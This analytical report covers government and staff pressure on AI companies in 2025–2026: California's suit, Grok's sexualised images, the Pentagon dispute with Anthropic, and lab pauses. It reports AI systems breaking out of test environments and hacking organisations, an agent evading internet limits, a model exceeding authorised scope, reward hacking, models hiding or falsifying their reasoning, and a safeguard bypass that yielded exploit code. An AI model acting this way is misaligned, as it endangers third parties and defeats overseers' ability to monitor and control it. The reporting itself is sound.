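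Bonta sued both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the corporation it controls. Neither of his two claims is based on the 2025 agreement. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the more serious threat to OpenAI is an injunction, which could restrict how the company tests models. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

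Bonta sued OpenAI even though California's finances depended heavily on AI, which gave the state a reason to avoid driving the industry away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

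### Grok's images of real people

Grok answers questions on X, the social network that xAI owned by late 2025, and it can also make and edit pictures. From late December that year, users replied to photographs of women and told Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

xAI and X restricted the tool in two main steps, each after several governments had acted.

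| Date in January 2026 | What governments and regulators did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to report on how it was dealing with the images | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep all documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | Britain's government condemned the new limit as insulting to victims | Limited image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers |
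| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Hours later, announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California ordered xAI to stop producing illegal images | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings | |

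The first step came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and a day after the Commission's order. It did little to address the complaint, because subscribers could still make the pictures on X and others could use Grok's separate app and website. A spokesman for the British prime minister said X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

The second step was much wider. X said that the Grok account would no longer edit images to put real people in clothing such as bikinis, for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where that was illegal.

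By then the threats were more serious. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have a service blocked in Britain. The British government had announced plans to bring into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia had already taken Grok offline. California opened its investigation only hours before X's announcement, so it was probably not the main cause, since engineers would have needed longer to build and test the new block.

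It isn't possible to say which government mattered most, because so many acted in the same ten days. Users, campaigners and journalists were also complaining, and US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. But the limit on generating images looks like a response to legal threats, because the company applied it only where the law required. If its managers had decided that nobody should make such pictures, they would have had no reason to leave the limit out elsewhere.

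The countries that had blocked Grok used access as leverage, much as Italy had. The Philippines, which had blocked it shortly after the second step, restored access on 21 January. Malaysia did so two days later, after X had introduced further safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on the condition that X kept its promises.

The safeguards did not work reliably. In early February Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked it to sexualise them. It often did, even when they said the person pictured did not consent.

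Investigations moved more slowly than the blocks. In February, British and Irish data protection authorities opened their own inquiries, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices. Ofcom said its investigation could take months, and that it was not investigating xAI over the separate Grok app, because of how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. By mid-February all three countries had restored access, but the British, European and Californian investigations were still open. As in Italy, the authorities obtained changes before anyone had ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

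### Speed, scope and permanence

Companies changed fastest when an authority acted against a product that people were already using. X announced its wider restrictions 12 days after India's demand, and OpenAI met Italy's first seven conditions within four weeks. The attorneys general took almost seven months from the start of Delaware's review to get OpenAI to change its plan, and more than a year to complete the terms. They could take their time because OpenAI could not safely finish its restructuring while they were considering it.

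Delaware and California's negotiation with OpenAI was the slowest and had the broadest result. It changed how the company is governed, which affects its models wherever they are sold. Italy got OpenAI to add privacy tools for users in Europe and an age question for users in Italy. The governments that acted over Grok obtained a worldwide limit on one kind of editing and a second limit that applied only in countries with a relevant law.

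OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are also the hardest to withdraw. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes about it. The weapons pledge that Google deleted had no such protection. Even so, the nonprofit controls OpenAI only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its board can give them up. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, and the attorney general would have that time to decide whether to go to court.

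xAI made its changes in software that it can alter at any time, so their permanence depends on whether regulators keep checking. Italy's conditions had the force of an official order, but an order to provide a form does not ensure that the company deals properly with the requests people send through it.

### Do strict countries only get products later?

A common objection to this kind of pressure is that it does not make AI safer, because companies launch the same product elsewhere and people in strict countries wait for it. Several launches seem to support this objection.

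Google opened Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. It planned to launch Bard in the European Union in June, but postponed the launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in Europe, said it had not received the information it needed. Bard arrived in the EU in July. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. It paused its European plans in June 2024, when the Irish commission asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and brought the assistant to the EU in March 2025, offering only text chat. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU the following spring. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so its delay is weak evidence about the effect of safety rules.

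In the first two cases, the regulator confirmed that it had asked for information or a delay, so regulation at least partly caused those delays. But companies have a reason to blame regulators, and some launches would have been staggered anyway because of translation or limited computing power.

Regulators reply that a delay is worthwhile if the company uses the time to improve the product. Italy's authority said it did not want to hold back AI, only to make companies follow European privacy law. The Irish commission said Google had given users more information and control before Bard's launch, and had agreed to report back after three months. The commission also listed changes Meta made before it began training AI on Europeans' posts in May 2025, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and measures to remove identifying details from the data. People in Europe therefore received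 a somewhat different product, with changes that protected their privacy but did not address the dangers of the models themselves.

Whether people elsewhere benefit depends largely on how much the change costs the company. Suppose a company would spend $2 million a year to maintain a separate European version of a product. It would save money by offering the European safeguard everywhere if that lost it only $500,000 in revenue, but it would keep separate versions if the loss were $20 million. A privacy notice loses a company little revenue, which may be why some of OpenAI's new information reached people outside Europe. A limit on pictures that many users want is more likely to lose it more than a separate version would cost, and X applied part of its limit only where the law required it.

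The objection does not apply to the agreements with Delaware and California, because OpenAI could not restructure in only some countries. It also has less force when a danger crosses borders. A European ban on releasing a model that helps with cyberattacks would not protect European companies from an attacker who used it in another country. A regulator would have to control whether the developer releases the model at all, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, and not only its access to one market.

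## The US government's pressure on Anthropic in 2026

Most of the people who pressed AI companies in the earlier cases wanted more caution, but in February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from defence work. OpenAI agreed to supply the military instead, then changed its contract after criticism. In June another US government department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models because of a weakness in their safeguards.

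### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for use on classified government networks since June 2024, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). He objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could combine them into a detailed picture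 of anyone's life.

The Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". The administration argued that Anthropic's exceptions let a private company make military policy, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic says it won’t give US military unconditional AI use* (2026) reported. It threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the supply chain label treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated Claude as essential to it.

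The two sides may have been close to a deal. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this suspicious because the phrase covered exactly the surveillance he was most worried about. The memo gives only Anthropic's side. Amodei later apologised for the tone of a leaked post, probably the same document, and said it did not reflect his considered views.

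| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | The deadline passes. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announce Anthropic's removal, and OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally excludes Anthropic (his letter arrives the next day) |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside the label under one law |
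| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under another |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear the case again |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

### What each side could withhold

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. Within months it had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. The label was more dangerous because Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

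Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no legal power to go so far. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) told military contractors that the label could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon work. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* of 5 March, the formal letter was as narrow as Anthropic had predicted.

An invented example shows how the decision could depend on the chance that a broad label would stand up in court. Suppose a narrow label would cost Anthropic $1 billion and a broad one $20 billion, while giving in would cost $3 billion in lost staff, customers and reputation. If Anthropic put the chance of the broad label standing at 5%, refusing would have an expected cost of $1.95 billion, less than giving in. At 20%, the expected cost of refusing would rise to $4.8 billion, so a company with less confidence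 in the courts might have signed.

Anthropic also had considerable leverage. Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. With the United States at war, an abrupt withdrawal would have hurt the military. But Amodei gave up this leverage in the same statement in which he refused the terms, by promising a smooth handover to another supplier. On 5 March he offered to keep providing the models at nominal cost throughout the transition.

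He made the promise because he thought troops should not lose important tools during combat. It also made it safer for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, because *p* in the earlier formula, the probability that Anthropic would cut off the military, was close to zero. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and it had found another supplier within hours of the deadline.

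### Two laws and two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One of the laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract did not fit that definition. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

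The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In September two of the three judges on the appeals court held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that whether the law applied depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice.

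The majority also relied on government evidence that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use, and that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This evidence is in tension with Amodei's written statement that the company never objected to particular military operations. The court had to decide only whether the government's fears were reasonable, not whether they were correct.

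If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of a safeguard, even one the supplier has disclosed and adopted in good faith. Anthropic argues that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a new hearing, while a Trump-aligned think tank opposed it.

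By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Going into December, the Pentagon could still bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

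### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

Employees of Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's two largest rivals, tried to stop their companies from taking its place. Their open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, called on both companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They hoped to weaken that fear by showing where staff at both companies stood.

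The number of signatures grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later counted almost 1,000 across both companies. In May, Lovely reported nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. The counts are compatible if people kept signing, so the May figure is the best available for the final total. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had publicly sided with Anthropic.

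The letter's signatories had identified the right problem. If every leading lab had refused, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the limits and using weaker models. But each lab could win business by accepting the Pentagon's terms while the others refused. The letter could show Google's executives that many OpenAI employees agreed with Anthropic, but they needed to know what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would sign. Altman reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day the ultimatum expired. Google signed its own classified agreement in April, despite another staff letter.

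### How OpenAI changed its contract

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February, in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. It said it had kept three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Critics noticed that the contract still allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Altman announced new wording on 2 March.

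| Subject | Wording of 28 February | Wording of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing law | No intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned in the surveillance clause | Covered by the ban on deliberate tracking and monitoring |
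| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Must follow existing law when handling private information | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human | No change announced |

There is good evidence that criticism caused the amendment. OpenAI announced the deal as finished, gave no sign that it planned to change it, and then changed it within three days. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deemed 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) quotes Altman's admission that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He first sent the new wording to employees in an internal memo, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, so he evidently had their objections in mind as well as the public's.

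Some users also left ChatGPT for Claude in protest, though it is unclear how many. OpenAI's previous Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over one year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). To cost OpenAI that much in lost subscriptions, about 830,000 users paying $20 a month would have had to stay away for a year. But OpenAI did not have to choose between its users and the contract, because the Pentagon accepted the new wording. Both sides could keep the deal without giving up much, which helps explain why the critics succeeded so fast.

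### Do the new limits bind the Pentagon?

OpenAI argues that they do, and that the contract is only one of several protections. The military reaches the models through a cloud service, so they don't run on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI operates the safety software itself, including automated classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Its staff will also help oversee the work. OpenAI thinks Anthropic's approach relied too heavily on written usage policies.

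*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that critics doubt the limits hold under existing laws and policies. Lovely calls the other labs' guardrails "easily subvertible" at best. The weapons clause supports this view, because it forbids only what law or policy already forbids, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the clause would no longer apply to that weapon. The surveillance clause bans only intentional use, so the two sides could disagree about whether it bans an analysis of foreign suspects that also included many Americans' records.

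The amended surveillance clause is still stronger than the critics' general charge implies. Buying and analysing Americans' location data can be legal, but the new wording prohibits using it to track them deliberately. If Amodei's memo is accurate, this is close to the protection that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a few days earlier. The Pentagon may have accepted it from OpenAI because it needed OpenAI more after expelling Anthropic. Which company was asking may also have mattered, which would fit Judge Lin's finding about Anthropic's criticism of the government.

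It is uncertain whether OpenAI could enforce any of this. If its classifiers blocked an analysis that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon might treat OpenAI as a supply chain risk too under the September ruling. OpenAI could point to its contract, but Anthropic also had one, and the Pentagon still treated it as a supply chain risk.

### Access to Mythos Preview

The government also influenced who could use Anthropic's strongest models, though Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. On 7 April it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 companies and other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it feared that attackers would use it. No outside pressure behind that decision is documented.

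By mid-April 2026, the White House was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in federal agencies, although the government was still trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

Two weeks later the White House opposed a plan to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 companies and organisations, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. One reported worry was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced access for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of work with the government and others beforehand, but no objection or order. The government may have delayed the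 expansion by a few weeks, but it evidently didn't reduce the number of organisations given access.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

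In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic gave the order as its reason for suspending access and disagreed with it. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had launched the product three days earlier, withdrew it within hours of the order and publicly objected, so it was not already planning to withdraw it.

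Officials had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested on the same tasks could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers gained almost nothing from this bypass, and keeping Fable 5 offline protected few people. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

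On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised the government:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release
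- prompt reports of serious bypasses
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary safety standard for the industry

Some of these promises extended cooperation that was already under way. The classifier was a direct response to the report behind the order.

There is no direct evidence that the order was punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. A different department issued it and gave a technical reason. Anthropic was also not the only target. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, although this was a request rather than an order.

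### Why Anthropic could refuse one department but not the other

The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change a contract, so Anthropic could refuse and accept the consequences. The Commerce Department used export law to stop a sale, and Anthropic complied the same evening, although it disagreed with the decision. The Defense Production Act might have let the Pentagon act without Anthropic's agreement too. The Pentagon instead excluded Anthropic, which punished the company but left its limits in place.

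Public support helped Anthropic bear that punishment. Employees and customers who admired the refusal gave the company a commercial reason not to back down, and its investors stayed. But these supporters could put little pressure on the Pentagon. They could leave a company that signed, as some ChatGPT users did, but the military could still buy from rival labs unless those labs refused too. Publicity may also have made a compromise harder, because any deal after 26 February would have looked like a retreat by one side. Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "master class in arrogance and betrayal".

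Anthropic's best new leverage came from its technology. Within weeks of expelling the company, officials were negotiating for Mythos Preview because no rival offered them an equivalent. That gave other agencies a reason to repair relations with Anthropic, but in November the administration was still in court defending the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. A lab that is ahead of its rivals may keep its limits and still find government customers, while one with a similar product can expect to be replaced, as Anthropic was in February.

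## The slowdown of 2026: a staff letter, paused training and models held back

On 24 February 2026, two days before Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic weakened its safety policy's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

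Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, testing or releases several times. On 28 July, shortly before the first pause, staff at AI labs had published a letter calling for slower development. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused the pauses, because a serious accident had preceded it and further accidents, failed tests and investigations followed.

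In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The table shows what each company stopped afterwards. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model by reward, comes later.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August (announced) | Training: OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, for two weeks | OpenAI had admitted on 21 July that its models attacked Hugging Face |
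| 31 August (announced) | Testing and training: Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests |
| By 25 September | Training, testing and use: OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access |
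| 28 September (reported) | Release: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |
| 30 November (announced) | Release: Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Training: it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January | Anthropic had found its misuse filters inadequate, and had listed on the stock market on 19 November |

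### A letter that threatened nothing

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories at launch, including some executives. They asked the government to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The letter was probably not a form of bargaining. The signatories did not say they would resign or strike if nobody acted, so in the earlier formula *p*, the probability that they would carry out a threat, was close to zero. They were also addressing the government, which did not depend on their labour in the way their employers did.

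The companies could endorse the letter because a rule that stopped everyone would set each of them back much less than stopping alone. Suppose a lab is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops training for six weeks and the rival carries on, its lead falls to six weeks. If a law stops both labs for six weeks, the lead is still 12 weeks when they resume, though both earn money later than they would have.

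A list of signatures can still carry an unspoken threat, because it shows managers which employees might leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, so the possibility was real. But executives supported this letter, so signing it carried little risk and was weak evidence that an employee would defy the company. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had put in writing in 2023 that they might leave.

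The letter is better understood as agenda-setting, and some direct evidence suggests that it worked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, about six weeks after the letter, Amodei (2026) named "pacing the frontier" as his goal and linked those words to the letter's website. By his account, though, he changed his mind for two other reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. The staff may still have supplied the name and made the idea easier to propose.

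Staff may have more influence when they choose an employer than when they sign a letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice once a few candidates do this. This is a mild form of bargaining, in which candidates withhold their labour from companies that lack the practice. Amodei names no company or practice, and he has a stake in the claim. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

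### OpenAI's two pauses in training

OpenAI announced the August pause in training three weeks after the staff letter and four weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack, so timing can't separate the effects of the letter and the attack. The company's plans are more informative. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, so something had made it change its schedule.

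The accident most likely caused the pause, since OpenAI says the accident led to its new containment systems. OpenAI also had a technical reason to pause. It said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and its policy requires safeguards at that level even during development. The staff letter is a poor explanation for the pause because its signatories wanted the government to slow every lab, whereas OpenAI paused alone for two weeks.

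The September pause was wider. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it act on other systems, for example by browsing the web or running code.

Reports differ on what led OpenAI to pause training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account that an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September and that the company stopped that run. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents only hours before the pause became public.

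If the Press Trust of India's account is complete, OpenAI's own alarm explains the decision, since outsiders did not yet know about the 20 September event. The Associated Press's account allows a larger role for outside pressure, because a company that has just told the government about agents on its websites has an obvious reason to show restraint the same day. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI probably had to consider how regulators would react to a second escape so soon after the first.

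On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry became public only after both of OpenAI's pauses in training, so publicity about it cannot have caused them. The companies might have known about it earlier, which could have made them more careful. But it covered the whole industry, so it does not explain why OpenAI stopped more of its work than other labs did.

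### GPT-6.1 Astra and Google's different choice

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a company changed its mind, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted it over safety concerns "voiced by its researchers". This agrees with the public explanation from OpenAI's head of safety systems.

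In this case, employees influenced a release decision without a petition. They tested the model and reported what they found as part of their job, and managers appear to have believed them. This was an ordinary form of preference-shaping, and it influenced a costly decision, which most petitions in earlier years did not do.

Outside pressure could still have affected how the managers responded, because they had to judge how much unauthorised behaviour in a test was too much. Another accident involving a released model would have hurt OpenAI far more than it would have a year earlier, since an attack two months before had led to investigations in Congress and California. In the earlier formula, that attack had raised the company's possible loss from ignoring its own researchers.

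Google faced much of the same pressure. KTVU reports that on 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry was also industry-wide. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that opposes Amodei's proposals.

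So neither an accident nor an investigation was enough to make a lab hold back its models. OpenAI's accident was more serious than Google's, and OpenAI also had a test result that counted against a specific model. Google may not have had such a result, or it may have applied a less strict safety standard. Outsiders cannot tell which without both companies' test records.

### Anthropic's pauses in August and November

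Anthropic's August measures are easier to explain, as they appear to be a response to hacking by its own model. In July, the company had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of work in which the breaches had happened, and paused its higher-risk training environments. (An environment is a simulated task in which a model earns rewards, and a badly designed one can reward cheating.) These measures closely match what had gone wrong, and the staff letter contained no request about cyber evaluations.

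The November announcement combined decisions made for different reasons. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

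On this account, the pause in releases, like OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, followed an inadequate test result. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. In June the Commerce Department's order had forced it to take Fable 5 offline for 18 days because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. After that, a company might rather delay a launch than risk having to withdraw the model. But Anthropic has published nothing that connects the order to the pause.

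The delay to pretraining is harder to explain because, according to Amodei, no security incident or credible concern about one had led to it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It said it would wait longer than six weeks if it was not satisfied by January.

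Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make the stated reason for the delay more credible, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without reassigning its researchers. But they also suggest that part of the delay may have been the time needed to move a huge training run to new clusters.

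The staff may have had some influence through persuasion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by Amodei, the chief executive. Because the two agreed publicly, outsiders cannot tell who had convinced whom.

The election is another possible cause. Democrats won the House on 3 November after a campaign in which many voters had turned against AI and data centres. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said regulating AI would be a top priority. A company that expects a law has a reason to show what a reasonable one might look like, which could explain why Amodei published detailed proposals on 30 November. The election explains the delay less well, because he had already committed to a slower pace in September.

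The stock-market listing gave Anthropic reasons both for and against a delay. KTVU reports that it raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised in a listing, so Anthropic could afford a six-week delay. But new shareholders usually want growth, and the share price was already falling. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Announcing a delay 11 days after the listing was therefore risky, which is some evidence of Amodei's sincerity. Knowing what Anthropic had told investors about its training schedule before they bought the shares would be better evidence.

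In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, a step its policy had stopped requiring in February, but it has not restored the old pledge. Amodei wrote that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company delayed without the kind of lead that might make doing so safe for its business. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them at any time.

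### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Axios published the most detailed account so far of what staff at the two labs thought. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

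The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to get the reward, which can include getting around safeguards. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it.

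The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated keeping future frontier models inside the companies, which could then sell products built on them without giving customers the models.

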